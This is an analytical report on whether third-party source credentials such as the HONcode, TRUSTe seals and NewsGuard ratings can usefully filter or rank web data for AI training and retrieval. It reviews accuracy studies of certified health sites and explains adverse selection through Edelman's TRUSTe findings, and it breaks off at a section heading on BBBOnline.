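# Source credentials as a filter for AI training and retrieval data, and why certification schemes fail

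## What a source credential is and how an AI system could use one

A source credential is a mark, rating or listing by which a third party vouches for a whole website or publisher, rather than for a single page or claim. The practice is nearly as old as the consumer web. *Review Of Internet Health Information Quality Initiatives* (Risk and Dzenowagis, 2001) compared thirteen quality schemes in health alone, among them the HONcode, a set of eight principles from the Health On the Net Foundation. Commercial websites of the same period displayed privacy seals such as TRUSTe's.

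Those marks were for human readers deciding whom to believe, but certifiers and raters now also have AI developers as customers. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a large part of the public web, and many of these models search the web again when a user asks a question. Both training and search need some rule for which sites to include and which to rank first. NewsGuard (2023), a company whose journalists rate news sites, launched a product for AI developers under the tagline "Training Machines with Trust Data". Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) announced in *Introducing Copilot Health* that Microsoft's health chatbot would elevate information from credible health organizations in 50 countries. It is still unclear whether credentials can reliably steer what models learn from and cite, but there are 25 years of experience with human readers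 to draw on.

### Kinds of credential

Certification has the most settled meaning. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, quoted in the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021), defines it as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated "fulfilment of specified requirements", in the wording reproduced by the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X in *Attestation*. For websites, this means that a source applies to an outside body, the certifier, which checks it against published criteria and grants or refuses the credential. A publisher that makes the same statement about itself has only issued a declaration.

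The Journalism Trust Initiative, which grew out of an idea from the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, certifies news outlets. According to its *FAQ*, an outlet assesses itself against 130 criteria and can publish the result as a transparency report. It then pays an independent audit firm to check its compliance. The certificate lasts two years, with a surveillance audit in between.

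A trust seal is the logo that a certified site displays, such as the TRUSTe mark at the foot of a web page. The seal is only an image, so a visitor has to assume that a certificate exists behind it and has not lapsed.

A site does not have to apply for a rating. NewsGuard's staff choose which sites to rate, score each from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and ask the site to comment on any shortcomings before they finish the rating.

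An approved list names the sources that a system admits or favours, whether or not they applied. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, explains how to restrict a model's searches to as many as 100 domains. Its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug admits PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, without any of these sources having a say.

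A graded rating easily becomes an in-or-out list once someone sets a cutoff score. In June 2026 NewsGuard (2026) launched a news chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources NewsGuard's staff have rated. NewsGuard excludes sources that promote provably false claims, sources run by a hostile foreign adversary, and sources that score below 60. The cutoff excludes a site scoring 59 but not one scoring 61, although their ratings barely differ.

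### Checking process and checking content

Process criteria concern how a site is run, such as whether it names its authors, dates its pages and discloses its funding. A content check tests whether what the site publishes is true. The first principle in Health On the Net's *The HONcode in brief*, "Indicate the qualifications of the authors", is a process criterion. An assessor can check this quickly without judging whether the medical advice is right. The Journalism Trust Initiative likewise does not fact-check individual stories, because it reasons that transparent and responsible editorial practices are more likely to produce reliable journalism.

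Several of NewsGuard's nine criteria concern disclosure, but the most important is whether a site repeatedly publishes false or egregiously misleading news, which an analyst can judge only by reading articles. The score still applies to the site as a whole, not to individual articles. Microsoft reminds teachers who use the ratings that the Seattle Times has a 100% score and still prints opinion pieces, which pupils must learn to recognise for themselves.

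Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ran ten automatic quality classifiers on about three million web pages and found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores was between websites, with the rest between pages of the same site. These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because the classifiers predict how useful a page is for training a model. They do suggest that judging a whole site gives real information about its pages but misses much of the variation among them.

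### How a model takes in the web

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the main text from each page, keep the languages they want, delete duplicates and filter out what they judge to be poor. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps in unusual detail. The software draws documents from categories such as web text, code and mathematics in set proportions, joins them end to end, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes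 a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The finished weights contain no built-in record of which site a given fact came from.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question arrives so that the model can answer from them and cite them. It doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes three steps: the model decides whether the question calls for a search, the system runs the search and returns the results, and the model writes an answer with citations. The system has to rank the documents it finds because it can pass only a few to the model. A common method converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close each document is to the question, without considering who published it.

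### Four points of use

Developers can use a credential as early as before training, when they can drop documents by source. They already do this with blocklists. In the pipeline that *CuraWeb* (2026) describes, removing exact duplicates cut 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion, and a list of spam and adult addresses then cut those to 39.1 billion. According to Ostendorff, the quality filters that do most of the selecting use only a page's text, and the identity of the source is used mainly in blocklists of this sort. Developers use these blocklists to remove junk, so keeping only certified sites would be much more drastic.

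During training, a developer can keep a document and label it. In the simplest version, described in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document's web address is placed before its text, and training ends with a "cooldown" phase so that the finished model also works without addresses. A certificate or a score could go in the same place. There is some reason to expect a model to use it. In a small experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), a model trained on conflicting statements from two named news sources learned to repeat the more reliable source's statements. The form of the label seems to matter, though. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model with address labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels, while labels stating a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. Those quality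 labels graded documents, not sources, so the comparison does not show how well source ratings would work.

At retrieval, the credential can enter the ranking as a reliability prior, a number attached to a source in advance that raises or lowers its documents. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the plainest possible formula:

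score = similarity to the question × reliability prior of the source

They set the priors by hand for each type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.57. An approved list is the extreme case, where listed sources have a prior of 1 and all others have 0. Microsoft's health chatbot uses a less strict approach. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, it "prioritizes referencing" the selected organizations.

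Last, the system can keep its selection of sources unchanged and show the reader a mark beside each citation. NewsGuard has offered its scores for this purpose since 2023. *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, a paper from a National Academy of Medicine project that YouTube sponsored, advises social media platforms to use a factual description, such as "Accredited Health Care Organization", with a link to what that means, rather than a flat label such as "credible". In a chatbot, readers would see no mark for pages that shaped the answer but weren't cited. According to OpenAI's guide, a model often consults more pages than it cites.

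### What makes a credential informative

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 pages are accurate and 300 are not, and that 30% of the accurate pages and 15% of the inaccurate ones are on sites with a seal.

| | Sealed | Unsealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Inaccurate | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 255 | 745 | 1,000 |

Of the 255 sealed pages 210 are accurate, or 82%, against 70% for the whole collection and 66% for the unsealed pages. So the seal is informative. What makes it so is the ratio between the two rates, 30% to 15%. Put as odds, the rule is:

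odds that a sealed page is accurate = odds before seeing the seal × (share of accurate pages with a seal ÷ share of inaccurate pages with a seal)

Here that is 7 to 3, times 2, or 14 to 3, which is 82% again. If accurate and inaccurate pages carried the seal at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the seal would provide no information about accuracy, however demanding the application. If the rates were reversed, with 15% of accurate and 30% of inaccurate pages sealed, only 54% of sealed pages would be accurate, compared with 70% of the whole collection. The result also depends on how many pages are accurate to begin with. If only 300 of the 1,000 pages were accurate, the original seal, with the same ratio of 2, would leave sealed pages 46% accurate.

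A seal can be informative and still work badly as a filter. A developer who keeps only the sealed pages discards 255 inaccurate pages but also 490 accurate ones, and still keeps 45 inaccurate ones. Ranking sealed pages higher loses less, since an unsealed page can still surface when no sealed page answers the question. How much accurate material a credential excludes therefore depends on where a developer applies it and how many good sources never obtained one.

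### The case for credentials, and six premises against

People who issue or hold credentials make three main points in their favour. The first is that credentials save work. *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* says that judging sources removes the need to evaluate every piece of information individually. Once a source has been judged, a computer can apply that judgment to billions of pages by looking up the domain. The same paper, from a project that began in 2021, predicted that machine learning would make large-scale checks of content more feasible. This has started to happen. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash, for example, scored every document on several measures, including factual accuracy. Credentials have therefore lost some of this advantage, though a lookup still takes far less computation than running a model over each page.

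People can also inspect a credential. Anyone can read the Journalism Trust Initiative's transparency reports and certificates, and NewsGuard publishes a written explanation of each score. A publisher who disagrees can dispute specific points, which an automatic classifier's score rarely allows.

The remaining argument is that credentials could give publishers an incentive to improve. CIMA, the Center for International Media Assistance, describes trust labels as a way to make good journalism more visible and move advertising money towards it. Reporters Without Borders and more than 190 outlets have asked the large platforms to build the initiative's certification into their algorithms, in an open letter that the initiative presents in *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants*. If a certificate brought readers and revenue, more newsrooms would have a reason to publish corrections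 and disclose their owners, but an automatic filter that drops a page without telling its publisher doesn't provide that reason.

The case against credentials rests on six premises.

1. Credentials check process, not truth. A site can name its authors, date its pages and disclose its funding while its claims are false. If accurate and inaccurate sites meet process criteria about equally often, the ratio in the example falls towards 1.
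2. The wrong sites seek them. A publisher with a good name gains little from a seal, and one that readers have reason to doubt gains a lot. This is adverse selection, in which the less trustworthy parties are the more likely to apply, and it could push the ratio below 1.
3. Too few people use them to sustain the certifier. If readers ignore the mark, sites have little reason to apply or pay for it, and the certifier runs out of money to check anyone.
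4. Once they carry weight, they are gamed. When a credential decides who gets traffic or citations, it becomes worth faking or buying, or worth satisfying on paper only. A ratio that someone measured beforehand no longer holds.
5. Certifiers and certified sources can be captured. Capture is control or undue influence by an interested party, for instance a government, an owner or a paying client. It can happen at the certifier, which then credits the wrong sites, or at a source that keeps its credential after its conduct has changed.
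6. Lists ossify. Ossification is the fixing of a list so that new, small or corrected sources cannot displace those already on it. The accurate pages without a seal then stay outside, however good they are.

Each premise can fail without the others, so the sections below test them one at a time. The first could be true and still do little harm if well-run sites also tend to be accurate, and the third matters much less for a list that an AI company pays for and maintains itself.

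## What health certification checks, and whether certified sites are more accurate

The HONcode offers the best test of the premise that credentials check process rather than truth. For more than two decades, researchers compared sites with and without its seal. Most of their results suggest that sites with the seal disclosed more about themselves. It is much less clear whether they were also more accurate, partly because few of the studies counted false statements.

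### The eight principles and the review

Health On the Net began certifying websites in 1996. Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler (2011), in *Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience*, summarised what a site had to do:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authority | State the qualifications of the authors |
| Complementarity | Support, not replace, the relationship between patient and doctor |
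| Privacy | Respect the confidentiality of visitors' personal data |
| Attribution | Cite sources and date medical pages |
| Justifiability | Back up claims about benefits and performance |
| Transparency | Present information accessibly and give a correct contact address |
| Financial disclosure | Identify sources of funding |
| Advertising policy | Keep advertising clearly apart from editorial content |

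The justifiability requirement comes closest to checking content, because sites must support their claims about treatments. But a site could cite a trial that did not find what the site reports.

A webmaster applied through the foundation's website and could start with a pre-assessment that listed any missing principles. An assessor then searched the site for a passage that met each principle and recorded the passage and its address. Where the assessor found nothing, the foundation told the webmaster what to add. After the webmaster made the changes, the foundation issued a seal unique to that site and valid for one year, then reviewed the site annually. Visitors could report a breach through the certificate page, and staff dealt with complaints within two weeks. A site that fell short got a warning and could then lose its seal.

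The seal also became harder to misuse. At first it was a plain image that anyone could copy. By 2000 it was meant to link to a page on the foundation's site that showed the certificate's status. By 2011 the foundation also hosted the image, so it could change the image when a site's status changed. According to the Health On the Net Foundation's *Privacy policy*, the seal also showed the date of the last review.

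Ball (2016) reports in *Twenty Years of Health On the Net* that the foundation rejected 20% of sites after the first inspection, and lists inappropriate content among the reasons. But assessors had little time to check the accuracy of the sites they certified. In 2017 Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues, in *Accessing Reliable Health Information on the Web*, gave the average length of a review as 80 minutes. The 2011 totals work out at about 1,350 pages per certified site, so an assessor who opened every page would have had less than four seconds for each. Eighty minutes is long enough to find a funding statement, but not to compare a site's medical advice with the evidence. Because the task was narrow, the results were fairly consistent, with human assessments reproducible 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the principle.

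### What the foundation said the seal meant

Health On the Net was open about this limit. Its staff wrote in *The Health On the Net Code of Conduct* that the code "does not intend to rate or assess the quality of information" on a site (Boyer, Baujard and colleagues, 1999). Ball, one of the foundation's founders, called the code a "process metric". The 2017 paper also explains that certification does not evaluate whether a site's content is true, but its next page tells users faced with contradictory information that they "can trust those sites that are HONcode certified".

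Both statements are defensible, since disclosure is a reason to trust a publisher, but few readers would distinguish between them. Burkell studied what consumers want from seals on health sites and found that they expected a seal to cover the quality of the information itself, which they felt less able to judge than things like authorship. Most seals relied on indirect signs of quality instead, so they seemed to offer more assurance than they did.

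This confusion was central to a dispute in 2000. In *Towards ethical guidelines for e-health*, an editorial in the journal he edited, Eysenbach (2000) complained that many consumers and even health professionals took the logo for an award. He argued that any code of ethics needed outside evaluation and enforcement. Timothy Nater, the foundation's executive director, and Célia Boyer, its web manager, objected in a letter that the foundation reviewed every applicant, insisted on changes, checked sites periodically and quickly identified most offenders. The journal printed their letter with Eysenbach's answer as *Debate about evaluation and monitoring of sites carrying the HON-Logo* (Nater, Boyer and Eysenbach, 2000).

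Eysenbach asked what proportion of the sites displaying the logo were breaking the code. He also pointed out that MEDLINEplus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for patients, displayed the logo under the heading "Awards", although the foundation's website stated that the code was not an award system. If a national medical library could present the seal that way, ordinary readers were unlikely to understand it correctly. Eysenbach was not a neutral critic, since he coordinated MedCERTAIN, a European project that planned to rate health sites and give a "gold" seal to those that passed external peer review. His question was still fair, and the letter contained no figures that would answer it.

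The only data in the exchange came from a 1999 study that Eysenbach cited. In it, Shon and Musen found that sites in the foundation's search engine displayed authorship, dates, references and sponsors less often than a random selection of sites from AltaVista, a general search engine. That would mean the early seal did not even indicate good disclosure.

In 2008, the foundation and the French National Authority for Health carried out a comparison that produced better figures. Boyer and colleagues reported in 2011 that 89% of French sites met all eight principles six to eight months after certification, compared with 0.6% of health sites that had never applied. The foundation's own assessors judged both groups, which could have biased the results, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

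The study shows that the review changed what sites disclosed, or at least selected sites that disclosed a lot. It did not measure accuracy, and the review process gives some reason to doubt that more disclosure meant more accuracy. If careful publishers tend to name their authors and funders without being asked, disclosure is a sign of care. But once a certifier tells each applicant which statements to add, careless publishers can add them without changing their articles. The statements then become a weaker sign of care, though a publisher's willingness to apply and make the changes may still indicate something about it.

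At least one respected publisher concluded that the seal gave readers too little information. Prescrire (2016), a French drug bulletin, explained that it had joined in 2008 hoping that certification would raise standards, and had let its certificate lapse in November 2010. It had found sites with opaque funding under the label alongside independent, high-quality ones, and considered the minimum requirements "too low". This is one publisher's judgment rather than a measurement. The finding about opaque funding seems to conflict with the 89% figure, because financial disclosure was one of the eight principles, but they could both be true if a brief funding statement was enough to pass.

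### Studies that measured accuracy

The best evidence for the seal comes from Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*. They collected 100 web pages about treating fever in children and divided them into more and less accurate by comparing them with advice from authoritative sources. Three of the visible features they tested were associated with accuracy: the HONcode logo, an organisation's domain name, and a copyright notice.

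Pages that identified an author were not more accurate, and neither were pages whose author had medical credentials. Advertising and a lack of up-to-date information were not associated with inaccuracy either. The logo therefore predicted accuracy even though several of the things assessors looked for when granting it did not. Most likely, the logo, like the copyright notice, was a sign that the publisher took care over its site. The result may also be partly luck, because testing many features on 100 pages can be expected to produce an occasional false positive.

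Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, tested credibility features rather than a certification logo. They recorded whether 121 sites on five topics, including ankle sprain and emergency contraception, gave their sources, their dates and the strength of their evidence. They measured accuracy by counting how many statements from published clinical guidelines each site included. Sites with these features tended to score higher, but the correlation was only slight to moderate. One reason is that 93% of the sites gave a source, so that feature could do little to distinguish accurate sites from inaccurate ones. Only 18% indicated the strength of the evidence.

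In *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, Zun, Downey and Brown checked twelve of the most popular health sites in February 2008 against a list of 123 items on heart attack, stroke, influenza and fever in children. They also gave each site up to five points for credentials, one of them for review by Health On the Net or URAC, an American accreditor. Sites with more credentials tended to cover fewer of the medical items (a correlation of −0.385), although with only twelve sites this could easily be chance. WebMD had all five credentials and Quality Health had none, yet each covered 31 of the 32 items on stroke. A single evaluator scored the sites, and the credential score combines certification with other features, so the study is weak evidence about Health On the Net's HONcode seal in particular.

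A more recent study, *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* (Ling, de Pieri and colleagues, 2024), compared sites with and without the HONcode seal. It took the top 20 consumer sites in Google searches about statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, and scored their accuracy on 20 items worth two points each. The eight sites with the seal averaged 16 points and the twelve without it 13.25. If the seal made no difference, a gap that large would still occur nearly one time in five. Wikipedia, which had no seal, scored highest, with 23. The site that ranked second in the search had the seal and scored 11 out of 13 on a separate credibility checklist, which no site exceeded, but only 9 out of 40 for accuracy.

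"Accuracy" in these studies mostly means completeness. None of the 20 statin sites contradicted an item on the checklist, and the low scorers had left items out. The twelve popular sites in 2008 also contained no incorrect or dangerous advice, whereas the same team had found six instances in 2002. An omission matters less to a system that draws on many pages than to a patient who reads only one, because another page can fill the gap. For an AI developer, the more important question is whether a credential helps to avoid pages with false statements. The statin and emergency studies can't answer it because their samples contained no such pages.

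*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) tested whether 15 common quality criteria could identify breast cancer web pages that contained false statements. Two clinicians read 343 pages from five search engines and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them. None of the criteria, alone or in combination, reliably identified those 18 pages. Pages that met more criteria were slightly less likely to contain an error, but the number of criteria met accounted for only 1.6% of the variation. A page's subject was a much better warning sign, with the odds of an error about 16 times higher on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine.

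The study included only 18 inaccurate pages, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But even a good seal would have helped little with this collection. Suppose that, as in the earlier worked example, 30% of the accurate pages and 15% of the inaccurate ones among these 343 had carried a seal. Keeping only the sealed pages would have raised the share of pages free of errors from 95% to 97%, and a developer would have discarded about 228 accurate pages to remove about 15 inaccurate ones.

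Certified sites were probably a little more accurate or complete than others on average. The ratio in the worked example was therefore probably above 1, but nothing here suggests that it was far above. The studies may well understate the ratio, because researchers usually took their pages from the top of search results, where the worst sites seldom appear. A raw crawl of the web contains many more of those sites, so the seal might separate good from bad more sharply there, though none of these studies tested that.

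### Studies that used similar criteria

Many other papers report that certified sites were of higher "quality", but they measured quality with checklists that resemble the HONcode. A common one is the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) benchmarks, which give a site one point each for authorship, references, disclosure of ownership and funding, and dates. All four closely match HONcode requirements. A site that has just passed the review should therefore score close to four, whether or not its articles are accurate.

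*A Cross‐Sectional Study of the Quality of Online Information on Periodontal Surgery* (Mak, Kaur and Meade, 2025) compared 55 sites about gum surgery. Every site with a HONcode seal or a similar seal called @TRUST scored four out of four on the study's benchmarks, while 30 of the 41 sites without either scored one. The correlation between certification and score was 0.828, but this is unsurprising because the benchmarks were not independent of certification. All 14 certified sites were also large health portals such as Healthline and WebMD, while most of the rest belonged to dental practices, so the comparison was partly between portals and dental practices.

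Another popular tool, DISCERN, overlaps less with the code. It has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Eight cover reliability, such as whether the page is balanced and makes its sources clear. Seven cover treatment, such as whether the page describes benefits, risks and what would happen without treatment. The last is an overall rating. DISCERN therefore gives points for some useful content that a HONcode assessor did not look for, but a page could earn points for describing the risks of an operation even if it gets the size of those risks wrong.

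Results with DISCERN are mixed. Of the 37 sites in *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* (2019), the 16 certified ones scored better on both DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks. *Diving into the Digital Landscape* (Baumgartner, Behr and colleagues, 2024) examined 49 sites about jaundice in newborns and found no significant difference between certified and uncertified sites on either measure, so in that sample the seal did not even predict disclosure.

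*The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization*, a 2021 review of sites about a treatment for liver tumours, shows the circularity most clearly because it scored the same sites on several measures. Certified sites scored higher on the JAMA benchmarks, the measure closest to the code, but not significantly higher on DISCERN, coverage of the treatment, or ease of understanding. Only nine website domains had the certificate, so the review could have missed a modest difference.

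The findings of a June 2026 study, *Quality and Readability of Web-Based Information on Fluoride in Arabic*, are harder to dismiss as circular. Certified sites had about five times the odds of a high DISCERN score, even after adjustment for whether a site named its authors and cited references, so the seal carried some information beyond those two disclosures. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 14), and a high DISCERN score does not prove that a site is accurate.

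Researchers sometimes overlook these distinctions when they cite one another. *Pelvic vein embolization*, a 2020 paper on information for patients, cited two studies to justify its use of the HONcode. The first, the study of fever pages, did measure accuracy. The second was the French comparison of certified and uncertified sites, which the paper cited as evidence that the seal marks reliable medical information, although that study had measured only whether sites followed the code.

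### Use of the HONcode after the scheme closed

Health On the Net stopped certifying sites in December 2022, but researchers kept treating its seal as a mark of quality. Baumgartner and colleagues searched in May 2023, using browser plug-ins to identify certified sites, and Mak and colleagues searched in October 2023. By then nobody was reviewing the sites each year, so a remaining seal could at best show that a site had once passed.

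Some papers acknowledge HONcode's closure. *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, published in November 2023, mentions it but still reports sites' HONcode status. The only certified site in that study scored below average on DISCERN, so the paper questions whether the seal is a sufficient measure of quality. *Mobile Apps and Websites With Breastfeeding-Related Content in Germany*, published in March 2026, notes that the service ended in 2022 but that some sites still displayed the mark.

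Others wrote as if nothing had changed. *A Dose of Clarity*, an October 2025 paper on knee injections, associates the seal with "high-quality scientific content". In September 2026, *A cross-sectional study on the quality and reliability of short videos* listed HONcode certification among its measures for videos about precancerous cervical lesions, although the foundation had designed the code for websites.

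AI developers favour medical journals as a source. If their training or retrieval data includes these papers, it will contain recent peer-reviewed statements that the HONcode indicates quality, but only some of the papers mention the closure.

### The National Academy of Medicine principles

Newer proposals are meant to avoid the HONcode's weaknesses. In 2021, with sponsorship from YouTube, the US National Academy of Medicine published principles for identifying credible health sources on social media. Microsoft has since used them for its health chatbot. Under these principles, a credible source should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. The requirements for objectivity and transparency largely match the HONcode's, including those on conflicts of interest and funding. The science-based requirement goes further because information must agree with the best evidence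 available at the time.

Someone would still have to judge whether a source meets that standard, and the academy's group proposed a shortcut. Accredited health care organisations, academic journals and government bodies could qualify because each already faces an outside check: accreditation for health care organisations, editorial and peer review for journals, and public accountability for government bodies. In practice, a source qualifies by its status, and a platform doesn't need to read what it publishes.

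It is unclear whether an institution's status predicts accuracy any better than a seal does, and the studies above give mixed results. Fallis and Frické found that pages on organisations' domains were more accurate. In the Arabic fluoride study, government and academic sites had about seven times the odds of a high DISCERN score compared with social media. But in the breast cancer study, the type of domain did not reliably identify pages with false statements. Zun and colleagues found that the US National Institutes of Health covered only 69% of their items on stroke, less than any other site they examined. This is a gap in coverage rather than an error, but it shows that an institution's standing is a poor guide to how well it covers a particular topic.

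In 2023 the academy, the World Health Organization and the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, an association of American doctors' organisations, extended the work to non-profits without accreditation, companies and individuals. A platform can accept a hospital's accreditation in place of reviewing its videos, but a company or a patient advocate may have nothing comparable. The platform then has to return to process criteria and check how each source handles evidence, conflicts of interest and corrections.

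### The Info-Score Santé

The Info-Score Santé, proposed in France in January 2026, would have given sources a letter grade based on process criteria. A source earns points for declaring interests, having its content reviewed, keeping it up to date, citing sources and publishing corrections. It loses points for practices such as appealing for donations. The total determines its grade, from A (best) to E. The French government rejected the proposal, but its scoring rules are explicit enough to try on two invented sites.

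The first site sells nothing, names its experts, declares their interests, sends every article to a reviewer, updates its pages and publishes corrections. Its main claim is that a supplement prevents heart attacks, but the trials it cites found only that the supplement lowered a marker in the blood. The site still meets every process criterion and scores 40, which puts it in class A. A competent reviewer might have caught the misreading of the trials, but the site earns its points for having a review, regardless of its quality.

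The second site is a blog by one doctor who reads trials carefully and reports them correctly. Nobody reviews the posts, and the doctor updates only some of them and has no system for corrections. The doctor asks readers for donations in a line at the bottom.

| Item | Points for the blog |
|---|---|
| Interests | 5 |
| Review | 0 |
| Updating | 2 |
| Sources | 5 |
| Corrections | 0 |
| Appeals for donations | −5 |
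| Total | 7 |

The blog is in class C because its appeal for donations cancels the credit it got for citing its sources, although the appeal has no obvious connection to whether the doctor reads trials correctly. A search system that ranked sources by class would place the false claim about the supplement above an accurate post explaining what the trials had found.

These sites are extreme cases, and on average the score might still slightly favour accurate sources, as the HONcode probably did. The bands also leave out a total of 22, so a source with that score would have no letter, and software that relied on the letter would need a separate rule for it.

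## Why untrustworthy sites may seek seals more than others

The second argument against credentials is adverse selection, a problem economists described long before the web existed. In 2006 Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, measured it for TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal.

### Who gains from a seal

The problem starts when sellers know more than buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains it with used cars. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, but buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. On average, those cars are worth $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody should pay $1,000. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and buyers face the same problem again. No price works,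 even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names and licences could help. Trust seals were a little like licences, but they came without a guarantee. TRUSTe's terms even prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

Whether a seal helps depends on how much it costs different applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when education can work as a signal to employers. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it doesn't make either group more productive. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, more productive workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while less productive workers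 don't because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then tell the two groups apart. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A seal separates honest sites from dishonest ones only if a dishonest site would lose more than it gained by getting one. A fee alone can't achieve this because every site pays it, so the certification check has to force a dishonest site to give up something profitable.

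With websites, the gains differ too. Edelman (2006), in a draft of *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, reasoned that a site will buy a seal if:

visitors × profit per sale × share of visitors who trust the seal × increase in their chance of buying > cost of the seal

The increase is small for a company like eBay, whose visitors already trust it, and large for an obscure site. In an invented example, 100 sites each have 100,000 visitors a year, half of whom trust the seal. Among those who trust it, the seal raises the chance of a purchase by 0.1 percentage points at a well-known site and by one percentage point at an unknown one. Honest sites make $10 on each sale, and dishonest ones make $16 because they also sell the customer's email address. A light check costs only the $2,000 fee. A strict check adds $1,000 of staff time and makes dishonest sites give up the $10,000 a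 year they earn from selling addresses.

| Type of site | Number | Yearly gain from seal | Cost with light check | Cost with strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, honest | 60 | $500 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Unknown, honest | 30 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Unknown, dishonest | 10 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |

With the light check, all the unknown sites buy the seal and the well-known ones don't. A quarter of the sealed sites are then dishonest, compared with a tenth of all sites and none of the unsealed ones. With the strict check, only the 30 unknown honest sites apply, so every sealed site is honest. Raising the price of the light check to $6,000 would make things worse, because the unknown honest sites would drop out and every sealed site would be dishonest.

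Lax checking alone could make a seal worthless. For sealed sites to be worse than the rest, some good sites must also go without a seal, as Edelman pointed out.

### Edelman's study of TRUSTe

Edelman (2009) published the revised paper under the same title. He checked which of about 529,000 of the most visited websites, according to a large US internet provider, were on TRUSTe's member list. To assess the sites' behavior, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites mostly automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

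Edelman disclosed his seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but the role is still a reason to be careful about his view that its ratings were a good measure of trustworthiness. The role is less likely to have distorted the comparison between sites with and without seals, since SiteAdvisor's software did not depend on whether a site had one.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
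| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The odds that a TRUSTe site was untrustworthy were 50 to 874, compared with 13,148 to 515,309 for other sites, an odds ratio of about 2.2.

Some of this gap could reflect the kind of site that buys a seal. Edelman therefore controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com, .org or something else. TRUSTe sites were still significantly less trustworthy, although his coefficients imply that the odds ratio fell to roughly 1.9. He then compared only "complex" sites, those with sign-up forms or downloads, because a site with neither has fewer ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The difference remained significant, but the implied odds ratio was only about 1.5. A good part of the original gap therefore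 arose because TRUSTe's members ran more complex sites.

The uncorrected figure is the relevant one for filtering a mixed collection of websites, because a developer who filters by the seal also gets the complex sites. Keeping only TRUSTe's members would have raised the share of untrustworthy sites from 2.5% to 5.4% and discarded more than 515,000 trustworthy ones. The ratio in the formula at the start of this report would be about 0.45, where 1 means that a seal is uninformative. Removing TRUSTe's members instead would not have helped, because so few sites had the seal that the share of untrustworthy sites would have stayed at 2.5%.

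Edelman also looked at how TRUSTe's membership had changed. By his measure, none of its 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4% because it includes members outside the internet provider's list of popular sites. He had no safety data from the earlier years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. The trend is at least consistent with TRUSTe's history. Large companies that hoped to avoid privacy regulation founded the scheme, and more controversial sites joined later, when the seal already had a reputation they could use.

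### BBBOnline's stricter checks

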